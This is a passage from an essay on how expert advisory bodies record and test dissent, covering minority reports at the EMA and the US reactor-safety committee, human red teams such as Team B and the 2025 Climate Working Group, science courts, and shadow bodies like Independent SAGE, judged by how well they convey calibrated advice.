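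Confidence levels alone would probably have made little difference in February 2020. SAGE did say that confidence in the modelling was low, and ministers could take that as a reason to wait for better modelling. The menu of options might have helped more if each option had come with the probable consequences of acting too early and too late. Ministers could then have judged whether the danger was already large enough to act on, even though the scientists were far from sure of its size.

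The government has not publicly committed to either change. The Cabinet Office answered in detail only Hallett's 19 formal recommendations, which did not include her proposals on wording, and passed her other findings to its policy teams. It did promise that SAGE would try to publish its minutes as soon as practicable in future emergencies, but ministers could still withhold advice if they thought releasing it would do harm.

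## Official ways to disagree: minority opinions, red teams and second panels

A minister can learn from a confidence level that a committee is unsure, but not that three of its members think its conclusion is wrong. To find that out, the sponsor has to give people an official way to disagree. It can let members publish their own opinions beside the main one, or ask other people to look for faults.

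### What agreement tells an outsider

Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. The philosopher Boaz Miller argues that a consensus is most likely to rest on knowledge when the experts come from varied backgrounds, use terms in the same way and reach the same answer from different kinds of evidence.

A split vote can be stronger evidence than a unanimous one if some panels report their chair's opinion as unanimous. Suppose a newspaper reader thinks a chemical is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then learns that all ten members of a panel think it is safe. She knows that each member is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If every panel reports its votes honestly, the odds that the chemical is safe are now nearly 5,000 to 1. But if one panel in ten simply adopts its chair's opinion and calls it unanimous, she should be only 76% sure.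 Ten honest, independent votes rarely all agree, so about 80% of the unanimous verdicts she reads come from panels that follow the chair. A reported split of eight to two in favor of safety would have shown her that the panel was honest, and she should then have been more than 99% sure.

Shared errors would weaken this result, because honest panels would then agree more often. But a reader who suspects that a body hides its disagreements still has reason to give less weight to its unanimous conclusions.

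Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, argue that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists. In their view, a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the discussion behind it, and a minority that the others cannot dismiss improves that discussion. If the public insists on unanimity, scientists have a reason to stop arguing or to hide their disagreements. Beatty and Moore recommend "deliberative acceptance", in which members who still disagree let a conclusion stand as the group's, and the group reports accurately how far its members agree. Readers would then learn that even the dissenters thought the conclusion had been reached fairly.

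In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues criticised the IPCC's sea-level range of that year. They argued that consensus had mattered most while the IPCC was establishing that climate science was credible, and that governments now needed to hear about extreme possibilities just as much as about the consensus. Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the 2007 report on physical science, and four colleagues replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) that it was misleading to say a drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk from rising seas. Even so, Dang points out in *Minority Reports* (2023) that outsiders can hardly tell how many IPCC scientists expect much worse effects than the reports describe.

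Pressure to agree can also do some good. Because SAGE's modellers had to agree on a single view, they looked into why one team's estimate differed. If that team could have published its own figure, perhaps nobody would have asked why. A rule on minority opinions therefore needs to make members argue over their differences before they record a dissent.

### When interested parties use the dissent

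Companies and campaigners can use a published dissent to make a strong conclusion look doubtful. Tobacco companies did this for decades by promoting the few scientists who disputed the harm from smoking. Dang proposes that when a group cannot agree, it should publish a minority report beside the majority's, and she calls this misuse perhaps the most pressing objection to her proposal. She also cites evidence that even modest scientific dissent lowers public support for environmental policies.

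She replies that dissenters should have to sign their reports, so that readers can find out who they are. She concedes that the practice may not suit every group, and that it works only if special interests have not already captured the group itself.

Naming the dissenter probably helps less than reporting how many members took each side, because few people who read about a dissent will investigate its author. If a company quotes the one member out of 32 who agrees with it, its opponents can quote the other 31. If the report omits the dissent, the dissenter can still give newspaper interviews that don't mention how many colleagues disagreed with her, and critics can call the omission a cover-up.

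Minority reports could also give fringe views an official platform. Because only members can write them, this risk depends mostly on whom the sponsor appoints.

The possibility of a dissent may improve a report even when nobody writes one. Dang quotes US Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who said that nothing was better than an impressive dissent at making the author of a majority opinion refine and clarify it. Pamuk makes the same case for scientific committees. Members who know that a colleague could publicly point out an overstated claim have a reason to correct it themselves.

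### Minority opinions in practice

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a standing committee of engineers and scientists, advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on reactor safety. Its *ACRS Member Guidance* (2024) describes how the committee writes its reports. A lead member reads a draft aloud, and the whole committee edits it line by line on a screen, taking informal votes if members can't agree on the wording. Staff and reactor companies may correct facts but not comment on the substance.

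The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Bylaws* (2026) allow any voting member who disagrees with a report's conclusions to add comments to it. She must first make a good-faith effort to persuade her colleagues. If that fails, she has until the Wednesday after the meeting to submit her text. Staff circulate it so that other members can endorse it, and attach it to the report with their endorsements. This design is good because it makes the dissenter argue her case before she writes and shows readers how many members agree with her.

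When the committee decides not to act, a member who thinks this leaves a safety concern unaddressed may also write to the commission herself, provided she makes clear that the views are her own and does the technical work without the committee's resources. This right may matter more in future, because a 2025 presidential order tells the committee to concentrate on licensing issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy", which may mean fewer reports to which members can attach a dissent. The bylaws also let members disagree in public, but not reinterpret the committee's position.

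The European Medicines Agency goes further and makes dissenters explain themselves. Its committee on human medicines has a voting member from each EU country and can add up to five other experts. If the committee cannot reach consensus, an opinion needs the support of more than half of all members entitled to vote, not just those present. Under its *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024), members who disagree must give their reasons in writing. The opinion names them, and the agency publishes their reasons. Because everyone who votes against an opinion must explain why, a written dissent looks less like a personal attack on colleagues.

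The European Medicines Agency's *Minutes for the meeting on 10-13 November 2025* (2025) record ten opinions on new medicines, all favourable. The committee adopted eight by consensus and two by 31 votes out of 32, with the same member dissenting both times.

Disagreement seems to be more common when the evidence is contested. Oger, Torqui and colleagues (2021), in *Oncology Products in the European Union*, studied 28 cancer drug applications from 2016 to 2020 in which the company had to defend its case to the committee in person, usually because major objections remained. The committee backed 17 of them, and between two and eight members dissented in nine of those cases. The researchers worked for the drug company Merck, but their counts came from public records. One month of minutes is too little to establish the normal rate of dissent. Still, the pattern suggests that doctors can learn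 something from the absence of dissent at this agency, since its members do speak up when they have doubts. Further research could check whether drugs that several members opposed run into trouble more often later.

At the US National Academies, committees also aim for consensus, but a member who cannot accept a report may attach a signed statement. In the National Academies' *Minority Statement* (1992), members of a panel on scientific misconduct complained that the panel had not agreed on a definition of misconduct, although setting clear boundaries for one was a main aim of its report. In 2011 the economist Anthony Lo Sasso was the only one of 16 members to dissent from a report on which preventive services American insurers should cover for women. He objected that the committee had worked too fast and had not applied a consistent standard to the evidence. The other members published a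 reply beside his statement.

Minority opinions are rare. According to Dang, panels at the US National Institutes of Health wrote more than 160 consensus reports between 1977 and 2013 and were free to add minority opinions, but did so only three times. She takes this as a sign that dissents would not multiply if more bodies allowed them. It may also mean that members found dissent too awkward, so a low rate of dissent is weak evidence that a committee's members agree. The Supreme Court, which Dang uses as a model, usually decided cases unanimously until the 1940s, but most of its opinions are now divided. The justices of the 1920s presumably disagreed too, but custom discouraged them from publishing their dissents.

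### Staff who disagree

The people who prepare the evidence may know about a problem that no committee member has noticed. At the NRC, an employee who thinks the agency got a safety question wrong can file a "differing professional opinion". The agency appoints a small panel of people who did not work on the original decision, and the employee can suggest candidates for one of the seats. A senior manager decides the case after reading the panel's report, and the employee can appeal.

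The procedure can be slow. In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, objected to a policy that let nuclear plants keep using certain cracked tubes in their steam generators. After years of delay, the agency asked its independent committee on reactor safeguards to act as the review panel. In 2001, about a decade after Hopenfeld objected, the committee concluded that plants could continue under the policy but that several of his concerns needed more research.

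*Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 155 disagreements in the FDA's reviews of new drugs from 2011 to 2015, 88% of them between disciplines or involving the agency's leadership. Only 12 were about whether to approve a drug. The FDA approved the drug in 11 of those cases, but required further studies or a plan to manage its risks. It attaches such conditions to many drugs, so the disagreements may not have caused them. Still, disagreement can affect the terms of a decision without reversing it, and an outsider who looked only at the approvals would miss this.

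### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

If nobody on a committee disagrees, the chair can appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to criticise the favoured plan. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments on devil's advocates. People made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they only received an expert's recommendation. The results were inconclusive for a more elaborate technique, in which the critic also presents a full alternative plan based on opposite assumptions.

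Sincere dissent works better than having someone play devil's advocate. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had a devil's advocate. Some groups did not know what the advocate really thought, some knew she disagreed with her assigned position, and others knew she agreed with it. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the advocates. Announcing that someone is playing a role apparently makes her dissent less useful, even if she believes what she says. In a related experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought up more arguments for what they already believed.

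Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported a similar result in 2002 with 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three on a business decision. Some groups began in agreement and others included a member who preferred a different option. Half of each kind also used a devil's advocate. When the groups then chose further articles to read, those that began in agreement mostly picked ones that supported their choice. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Confidence explained much of the difference, because the groups that agreed felt surer and so saw less need to read opposing articles. *Disagreement and the Ethics of Belief* offers another explanation, that people reason better about beliefs they hold than about beliefs they have agreed to defend.

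These experiments suggest that a sponsor gains more from appointing a member who sincerely doubts the prevailing view than from telling a believer to argue against it. However, none of them measured calibration directly, and the participants were not advising a government. A devil's advocate is still worth having when no sincere doubter is available.

### Red teams for British emergency planning

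A red team is a group officially assigned to find faults in a plan or assessment. In July 2024 the first report of Hallett's inquiry into Covid-19 recommended that all four UK governments use red teams from outside government and the civil service in emergency planning. It found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, and had planned mainly to cope with mass illness instead of preventing it. Ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and advisers had lacked the freedom to dissent, and Hallett blamed "groupthink".

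In January 2025 the government replied that it supported the use of red teams. How much they help will depend on who joins them. Civil servants told to criticise a colleague's plan are devil's advocates, and they may need that colleague's goodwill later. Outsiders have less to lose, but they need to know enough about hospitals, schools and laboratories to find important faults. In 2015 the ideal recruit would have been a coronavirus specialist who already thought the government was wrong to plan only for flu.

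### Team B and the Soviet threat

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the US director of central intelligence, let a team of outsiders, known as Team B, compete with his own analysts in assessing Soviet nuclear forces. A presidential advisory board had pressed for the exercise, partly because earlier official estimates had missed how fast the Soviet Union was building missiles. Team B saw the same secret evidence as the analysts and worked in three groups. The groups on air defence and missile accuracy attracted little controversy, but the one on Soviet strategic aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became notorious. The organisers had deliberately filled it with people who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

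Pipes's group concluded that the agencies had been too optimistic and that Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. The group found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a working system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway and that the lack of evidence could be a sign of this. Someone who treats both evidence and its absence as support for a belief can only become more confident, whether or not the belief is true.

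An internal CIA review in 1989 found that the agency had overestimated the growth of Soviet strategic forces every year from 1974 to 1986. The analysts whom Team B criticised were therefore already too pessimistic, and the outside panel had pushed for a correction in the wrong direction. The official estimate that followed the exercise was more pessimistic than earlier ones, though participants disagreed about how much of this was due to Team B.

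A Senate committee reviewed the episode in 1978. It accepted some of the group's criticisms of how the analysts worked, but objected that the group's members came from only one side of the debate. Pipes maintained that the group had been right about what mattered most, Soviet intentions. Claims about intentions are harder to check than claims about bombers, and both sides could cite evidence from after the Cold War.

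### The Climate Working Group

In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five critics of mainstream climate assessments to review the science. They were the climate scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. The five, known as the Climate Working Group, wrote their report in about two months, and the Energy Department published it on 29 July. They argued that warming caused by carbon dioxide would probably do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good. On the same day the Environmental Protection Agency cited the report in a proposal to repeal the legal basis for limits on car emissions, its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public.

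Wright said that he had not controlled the group's conclusions. All five members had published similar views before he chose them, so he had little need to. The department invited public comments on the report only after the other agency had started using it.

More than 85 scientists, all volunteers, responded with a review of over 400 pages, accusing the group of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting studies. Zeke Hausfather's team had found that most past projections of global temperature were consistent with the warming that followed. He complained that the group had ignored this result and used one figure from the supplement to his team's paper to cast doubt on the models. The National Academies paid for their own assessment and concluded in September that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since become stronger.

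Two environmental groups sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and Wright dissolved the advisory group in early September. In January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the department had broken the law because the advisory group had not met in public and lacked a balanced membership. The Environmental Protection Agency repealed the finding the following month, relying on legal arguments rather than the advisory group's science.

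In 2017 Koonin himself had proposed a much better procedure, a public exercise in which a red team would criticise a climate assessment, a blue team would defend it, and the two would exchange written replies until their remaining disagreements were clear. The 2025 group had no blue team. No one had to reply to its report before the government used it, and the group did not have to respond to critics.

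Sincere dissent helped in the experiments because the dissenter had to argue with people who disagreed. The five members were sincere dissenters, but they all shared one unpopular view. They were in full agreement, like the groups in Schulz-Hardt's experiment that mostly read articles supporting their own choice. The same was true of Pipes's group.

George W. Bush's earlier administration, which was also sceptical of climate policy, had asked for a second opinion in a better way. In May 2001 the White House put its questions about climate science to the National Academies, which chose the panel. Its 11 members included Richard Lindzen, a prominent sceptic, and James Hansen, who had warned Congress about global warming in 1988. Within about a month they reported that they generally agreed with the IPCC's account of human-caused warming. They also criticised the IPCC's summary for policymakers,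 which they thought emphasised the reasons for uncertainty less than the full report did. This was more useful to the White House than simple praise or a list of faults, because it separated the claims that had survived scrutiny from the way the IPCC had presented them.

Days later Lindzen wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the press had misrepresented the report and that scientists had reached no consensus on what caused long-term climate trends. If he disagreed with his colleagues about this, a signed statement in the report would have let them reply and shown readers where he differed.

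### Telling a fair challenge from a hostile one

A sponsor can judge a red team by how often it would find fault with good work. Suppose 30% of an advisory body's assessments contain a serious error, and a fair red team reports a serious error in 70% of the flawed assessments and, by mistake, in 20% of the sound ones. When it reports one, the probability that the assessment is flawed rises from 30% to 60%. A team of committed opponents might report an error in 95% of the flawed assessments and 90% of the sound ones. Its criticism raises the probability only to 31%, so the sponsor learns almost nothing from it, even if the list of faults is long.

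The opponents could still have found a real error, so the sponsor should check their arguments. Few ministers can do this themselves, and the most obvious candidate to do it for them is the panel that wrote the original assessment. If that panel has to reply in writing to each point, and a third group without a stake in the dispute reads both texts, a weak objection is unlikely to survive. Team B's opponents could reply, but no neutral group decided between the two sides.

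A red team should report before the decision, while its findings can still change the outcome. A later report mostly supplies arguments to people who already disliked the decision. The sponsor should also announce the team's members and questions in advance, so that it cannot keep commissioning reviews in private until it gets the answer it wants.

The European Medicines Agency has a routine procedure that meets several of these conditions. A company whose drug the committee rejects can ask for a re-examination. The committee appoints different members to lead the new assessment, and they may consider only the points the company raises and the data available the first time. The limit on data is valuable because it makes the re-examination a test of the committee's judgement rather than of the company's ability to produce new evidence. Oger and colleagues found that companies requested a re-examination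 in seven of 14 cancer-drug cases that began with a negative opinion, and that the committee changed its mind in three.

The committee reversed itself in three of seven cases, which shows that the new leaders do not simply defend their colleagues' work. However, the whole committee votes again, so its members may repeat any error they share. Companies can ask for a second look at rejections, but nobody has a similar right when the committee approves a drug, which means the procedure can correct excessive caution about a drug but not excessive confidence.

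### Science courts

In 1967 the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more formal kind of challenge. An institution, soon known as a science court, would settle disputed facts before politicians decided what to do about them. A presidential task force worked out a version in 1976. Advocates for each side would list the factual claims they considered important, and each could accept or challenge the other's. Unchallenged claims would stand. The advocates would argue over the rest in public and question each other's evidence before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the dispute. These judges would publish what they thought was true and how uncertain it was, without recommending a policy.

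The procedure could help calibration because it narrows a broad dispute to specific claims and makes each side answer questions from people looking for its weakest point. Unlike Team B and the Climate Working Group, it also keeps advocates from serving as judges.

Critics such as the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so cleanly. People who disagree about nuclear power often disagree about which facts matter, so drawing up the list of claims already settles part of the argument. An adversarial hearing also rewards skilled debaters, and advocates have little reason to volunteer evidence against their own side. A "verdict" might then give a provisional scientific opinion more authority than it deserved, as ministers did with the Southwood report on BSE.

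A dispute in Minnesota showed how hard it was to start such a court. In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich offered one to farmers who were fighting a high-voltage power line, and he wanted it to consider the line's effects on health. The farmers also objected to how the state had chosen the route and taken their land. They would not accept a hearing that left out these questions, and the hearing never took place.

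The FDA came closer in 1980, when three outside scientists held a public inquiry into the sweetener aspartame. They heard from the manufacturer, critics and the agency's own staff, and concluded that aspartame was unlikely to cause brain damage but that studies in rats had not ruled out brain tumours. They advised the agency to withhold approval pending more tests. The FDA's commissioner disagreed with their reading of the rat studies and approved aspartame in 1981. Large studies of people have since found no link with brain tumours, so the scientists' worry was probably unfounded, although that does not make it unreasonable given the evidence in 1980.

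Pamuk revived the idea in her book *Politics and Expertise* (2021), with ordinary citizens as the jury. Scientists would argue for rival views, and the jurors would judge those views for policy purposes. This meets Nelkin's objection, because citizens have as much right as anyone to weigh the values in a dispute. But it makes the problem of skilled debaters worse, because laypeople are less able than scientists to notice when a confident witness has left something out.

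## Unofficial rival bodies

Minority reports, red teams and science courts all need the sponsor's consent, but experts outside the official body who think its advice is wrong can set up a rival without asking anyone. The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Shadow Science Advice*, calls such groups shadow advisers, after the shadow cabinet of the British opposition. They work outside the government's system and offer policymakers a credible alternative to the official advice. Pielke thinks they should behave like a loyal opposition, which attacks the government's policies but accepts its right to govern.

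During the Covid-19 pandemic, volunteers who distrusted the official advice founded shadow advisory bodies in Britain (Independent SAGE), the Netherlands and Sweden. Other shadow bodies formed when advisers dismissed by a government kept working without it, as American air pollution specialists did in 2019. Since 2025, US medical societies and groups of states have issued vaccine recommendations that doctors can use in place of federal ones.

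How a rival body formed affects how strongly its disagreement counts as evidence against the official advice. People who are satisfied with that advice seldom volunteer to found a rival, so a minister should expect volunteers to object. She can learn little from the objection alone and has to look at their arguments. A dismissed panel's disagreement is somewhat stronger evidence, because its members were chosen before the dispute began, though usually by an earlier government with its own views.

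### Independent SAGE

Sir David King, a former UK chief scientific adviser, launched Independent SAGE on 4 May 2020. The government was still keeping SAGE's membership secret, and newspapers had just reported that the prime minister's political adviser, Dominic Cummings, had attended its meetings. According to *What the COVID-19 pandemic reveals about science, policy and society*, King wrote that he was worried because outsiders did not know how SAGE reached its decisions and journalists could not properly challenge the chief advisers. The government published the names of SAGE's members on the day Independent SAGE first met, but the new group's later chair, the virologist Deenan Pillay, did not claim credit for the timing.

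The group had about a dozen unpaid members, mostly professors of public health, virology, mathematics and behavioural science. An activist organisation called The Citizens, founded by the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, ran the broadcasts and social media for about £2,000 a month, mostly from donations. The journalist Laurie Clarke reports in *Covid-19's rebel scientists* that one appeal raised about £40,000 from 1,600 people. The Citizens also had its own grants, including $450,000 from the investment company of eBay's founder. It said it had no influence over the scientists' advice.

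From June 2020 the members of Independent SAGE held weekly online briefings to go through the latest figures and take questions from the public. The group counts 139 briefings and 62 reports by December 2023, when it stopped most of its work, though it has not disbanded.

Unlike SAGE, the group recommended policies. It called for local contact tracing, financial support for people in isolation, compulsory masks and border controls. In summer 2020 it adopted the goal of eliminating the virus from Britain. Looking back on their first year, members wrote that they had given advice once they thought the evidence was sufficient, without waiting for it to be conclusive. They also admitted that close, like-minded colleagues risk groupthink, and that their effect on the UK government had been indirect at best.

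A group that chooses its own questions can cover what the official body leaves out. *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* (Michie, Ball and colleagues, 2022) describes such a gap in July 2021, when the government was about to lift nearly all restrictions in England. SAGE's modellers projected what would happen if it did, but not what would happen if the remaining restrictions stayed, apparently because nobody had asked for that. Susan Michie belonged to both Independent SAGE and SAGE's behavioural sub-group, so she had an interest in how the two bodies compared, but a minister could hardly judge how much harm reopening would do without a projection for keeping the restrictions.

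Independent SAGE was less willing to show its disagreements. Allyson Pollock, a public health professor and one of the first members, thought the evidence was too weak to justify compulsory masks or mass testing. She asked to add a note of dissent to the reports on both, but her colleagues refused. Clarke quotes an email in which Pillay described the group as "generally similar-minded experts" who wanted to influence policy quickly, and warned that minority reports would reduce their impact. In September 2020 the group did not renew Pollock's membership. It later told Clarke that industries such as alcohol and gambling had exploited talk of complexity to block public health measures. That risk may be a good reason to word a dissent carefully, but leaving it out meant that readers of the mask report had no way of knowing that a member thought the evidence inadequate. Independent SAGE had been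 founded to be more open than SAGE, whose habit of giving a single view had the same drawback.

### Whether it was better calibrated than SAGE

SAGE and Independent SAGE shared people and evidence. Six of the seven members of Independent SAGE's behavioural group in 2021 also sat on SAGE's behavioural sub-group. Independent SAGE did no modelling of its own and mostly used the work of SAGE's modellers. Christina Pagel, who presented its weekly figures, told Clarke in 2020 that the two groups' advice very rarely diverged. When both groups said that infections would rise, a minister therefore had little more evidence than if only one had said so.

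Where the official and rival bodies did differ, it was often over what to do. Britain never tried to eliminate the virus, so nobody knows whether it could have done so as New Zealand did. In May 2020 Independent SAGE advised against reopening English schools on 1 June, because waiting two more weeks might halve children's risk of infection. Schools partly reopened anyway, and researchers later counted 55 outbreaks in schools and nurseries by mid-July, when some 900,000 children were attending on a typical day. Independent SAGE may well have been right about halving the risk, but the risk was small to begin with, and whether halving it justified keeping children at home is a question of values.

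Some of Independent SAGE's warnings were too vague to score. When it launched its weekly briefings in June 2020, the group said that tens of thousands of people could die even if infections stayed level. Britain was then recording roughly 100 deaths a day, which would come to 36,500 in a year. Deaths fell to about ten a day by late August, but a second wave then killed more than 80,000 people by the following spring. The warning included no probability or date, so supporters and critics can still disagree about whether it was right.

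The best-known test came in July 2021. The health secretary had said that cases could reach 100,000 a day after the reopening, and members of Independent SAGE signed a letter in the *Lancet* that repeated his figure. Independent SAGE itself called the reopening "reckless and mistaken". Recorded cases peaked at about 45,000 a day and began to fall within days. The group told Clarke that people had been more careful than the rules required, and that Britain still had far more infections and deaths than most of its neighbours. Both points are reasonable, but the group had expected people to use their new freedom and so misjudged how they would behave, even though human behaviour was one of its specialities.

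One member, Anthony Costello, had used the same number earlier. According to Steerpike, a *Spectator* column hostile to the group, he said on 12 June that Britain would have 100,000 new cases a day within a month. In the same interview he said that true infections were more than double the recorded ones. His forecast was about twice the peak of 45,000 recorded cases, but it was nearly right if he meant all infections, which by his ratio would have reached at least 90,000.

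SAGE did not do clearly better. UnHerd (2024) describes a study that criticised its forecasts for the same month. SAGE had expected between 100 and 10,000 hospital admissions a day, and the peak was about 1,000. The range contained the peak but was so wide that a minister could have used it to justify almost anything. SAGE also said that cases would "almost certainly" stay extremely high all summer. The study counts this as a failure because cases fell soon after the reopening. But they levelled off at more than ten times the rate in May, so whether the forecast failed depends on what "extremely high" means.

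A fair comparison of the two bodies' calibration requires forecasts from both on the same questions. Suppose that SAGE says 60% and Independent SAGE says 80% on every question, and that one of them is perfectly calibrated. An observer could choose Independent SAGE if more than about 70% of the events happen, and would need about 55 independent questions to limit the chance of choosing the wrong body to one in twenty. Independent SAGE wrote 62 reports, so one dated forecast in each would have been about enough, if SAGE had answered the same questions and the answers had not all depended on the same wave of infections. Neither body kept such a record, so nobody can show that Independent SAGE was better calibrated, although it was more open about its data and reasoning than SAGE was in early 2020.

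### Pielke's criticisms and the replies

Pielke's first complaint is that the name Independent SAGE could lead casual followers of the news to mistake the group for the official committee. Journalists sometimes made this mistake, and in May 2020 Labour's deputy leader, Angela Rayner, credited SAGE with Independent SAGE's report on schools. Ian Boyd, a member of SAGE, told Clarke that the founders had used the name to create unnecessary friction. Members of the rival group corrected reporters who confused the two and later acknowledged the problem, but they kept the name. The confusion matters because a minister who wrongly thinks that her own advisers oppose her policy will misjudge how sure they are.

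Pielke also objects that the group used the slogan "following the science" while it campaigned for particular policies, which he calls stealth advocacy. The statistician David Spiegelhalter similarly told Clarke that scientists can assess the harms and benefits of an action but, unless the answer is obvious, cannot conclude from science alone what people should do. Pillay replied that he had once agreed with Spiegelhalter, but the pandemic had changed his mind because the whole response was political. In their review of the first year, members openly described their role as that of "issue advocates", a term from Pielke's earlier work, but far fewer people read the review than saw the slogan.

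Melanie Smallman, in *The idea that government advisers can separate science and politics is bogus*, doubts that any rival panel can be more independent than the official one. She worked for two government chief scientific advisers and cites an earlier dispute over badgers, which spread tuberculosis to cattle. In 2007 an official group that had spent years on a large field trial concluded that culling could not contribute meaningfully to controlling the disease. King, then the government's chief scientific adviser, convened five other experts, who reviewed the same results and concluded that culling could help. Unlike the official group, his panel did not consider cost or practicality. The two panels agreed about much of the evidence but disagreed about what counted as a useful result.

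The most serious charge against shadow advisers is that they damage trust in expertise generally. *The Post-Normal Challenges of COVID-19* argues that Independent SAGE further undermined the legitimacy of official advice. The Citizens did not help by publishing a promotional video with doctored footage of Vallance and Whitty, which it removed after complaints. Members reply that secrecy had already damaged trust before the group formed, and Vallance later said it had been a mistake not to publish SAGE's papers sooner. Hostile newspapers also contributed. *Normal Island* notes that the *Daily Mail* called the group a "left wing cabal" the day after it formed.

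Pielke thinks the harm was much worse in the United States. Scott Atlas, a Stanford radiologist, attacked the government's health experts in the media before President Trump made him a White House adviser in 2020. Public trust in the CDC fell sharply that year, and Pielke blames the campaign against it. The timing fits, but the CDC had also botched its first test for the virus and reversed its advice on masks, so the fall in trust may have been reasonable. If the CDC had become less reliable, lower trust in it was better calibrated, and the trust it lost was not worth protecting.

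In *Improve how science advice is provided to governments*, Pielke says that shadow advisers can push governments to be more open, and that a group in the Philippines improved decisions there. He does not want to silence such groups, but he said in ALLEA's *It Is Really Important for Experts to Know When They Are Helping* that experts who cannot tell whether they are helping should perhaps slow down and find out.

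### The Dutch Red Team and Sweden's Vetenskapsforum

The Red Team, a Dutch group, formed in 2020 because the government had not appointed official critics of its Covid policy. Its members tested government advice against research, foreign experience and simple logic. Pielke prefers the Red Team's approach to Independent SAGE's because the Red Team's members said plainly that they were there to contradict the official side and had no official status. In 2021 they withdrew from public debate but kept working in the background. They explained that the cabinet had chosen to limit the virus instead of trying to suppress it, and that repeating their advice would become "nagging, whining or activism" and add to unrest.

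This was considerate, and it kept the argument about evidence separate from the argument about policy. But a group that stops speaking in public because the government has made up its mind cannot warn the public if the situation changes, and outsiders cannot check advice it gives privately.

In Sweden, critics of the Public Health Agency who wanted much stricter measures founded Vetenskapsforum Covid-19 (Science Forum Covid-19). They promised an "unbiased" assessment of the science, though Pielke thinks no such group can claim to be unbiased. Forecasts from April 2020 suggest that both sides were too confident. A team of modellers, some of whom later joined the forum, estimated that Sweden's strategy would lead to 96,000 deaths, with a 95% interval from 52,000 to 183,000. About 10,000 people had died by the end of the year. The agency estimated that about a quarter of people in Stockholm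 would have had the virus by 1 May, but tests from around that date found antibodies in 7.3%. Antibodies take a few weeks to appear, which explains some of that gap but probably not all of it.

The modellers predicted too many deaths, while the agency was too optimistic about immunity. A minister who had compared the two forecasts in April would have had good reason to doubt both. In 2022 an official commission partly agreed with each camp, finding that Sweden should have acted faster and more forcefully in early 2020 but that relying mainly on voluntary measures had been broadly right.

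### The air-quality panel that met without the EPA

In October 2019, twenty of the specialists whose panel the EPA had disbanded in 2018 met near Washington as the Independent Particulate Matter Review Panel. Christopher Frey, an environmental engineer who had once led the agency's air-quality committee, chaired the panel. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, hosted the meeting, and a former head of the EPA's own advisory committee office helped run it. The members copied the official procedure as closely as they could. They reviewed the same draft that the agency had sent to its official committee, answered the same kind of questions, heard public comments and deliberated openly.

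They concluded that the limits on fine particles did not protect public health. They advised cutting the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to between 8 and 10, and the daily limit from 35 to between 25 and 30. The EPA kept both limits in December 2020. In February 2024, under a new administration, it lowered the annual limit to 9 but left the daily one at 35. In November 2025, after another change of government, the agency asked a federal court to strike down the new annual limit.

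In 2022, most members of the official committee chose the same annual range as the panel. This is limited confirmation, because some of the same people took part in both. Lianne Sheppard, who chaired the committee, had sat on the independent panel, as had several of the specialists who advised the committee. Frey had by then joined the EPA as a senior official. The World Health Organization provides somewhat better support. In 2021 it halved its recommended limit, from 10 to 5, though the limit reflects what would be healthiest, not what a country should enforce.

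Only the estimates behind a limit can be calibrated, because the limit itself is a decision. A large study of older Americans published in 2017 found that death rates rose by about 7.3% for every extra 10 micrograms. If that is right, a county that cuts its level from 11 to 9 should see about 1.4% fewer deaths in this group. Researchers would need data on millions of people to detect so small a change, but they can get it from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. If the panel had published its own estimate with a range, anyone could now compare it with how death rates change in the counties that clean up and in those that do not.

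Copying the official procedure also let readers compare the panel's answers with the official committee's point by point, since both considered the same draft. The EPA could not object that the outsiders had skipped public comment or answered an easier question.

### David Nutt's drugs committee

After his dismissal, David Nutt founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs in January 2010, with money from a hedge fund manager. Several scientists who had resigned from the official council joined him. The committee, now called Drug Science, became famous that November for a ranking of drugs by harm, published in the *Lancet*. At a one-day workshop, members scored 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm, nine to users and seven to other people, and then weighted each kind by how much it mattered. Alcohol ranked as the most harmful with 72 points out of 100, followed by heroin with 55 and crack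 cocaine with 54. Tobacco scored 26, cannabis 20 and ecstasy 9.

Critics objected that alcohol's total partly reflects how many people drink. Heroin might well overtake alcohol if it were legal and sold in every supermarket. Nutt and his co-authors had themselves written that a drug's legal status and availability affect its harms. In 2015 they helped 40 experts from across the European Union repeat the exercise, with nearly the same result. This shows that other experts who use the method agree, but the result can't be checked against a true answer because the method combines facts with weights.

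The committee could build a track record by predicting the effects of changes in the law. When the government moved cannabis to a less serious class in 2004, opponents expected more people to use it, but surveys over the next few years showed use falling. If the committee had forecast an 80% chance that use would fall, and had made twenty other forecasts like it, that record would give ministers a far better reason to listen than its members' anger at a dismissal.

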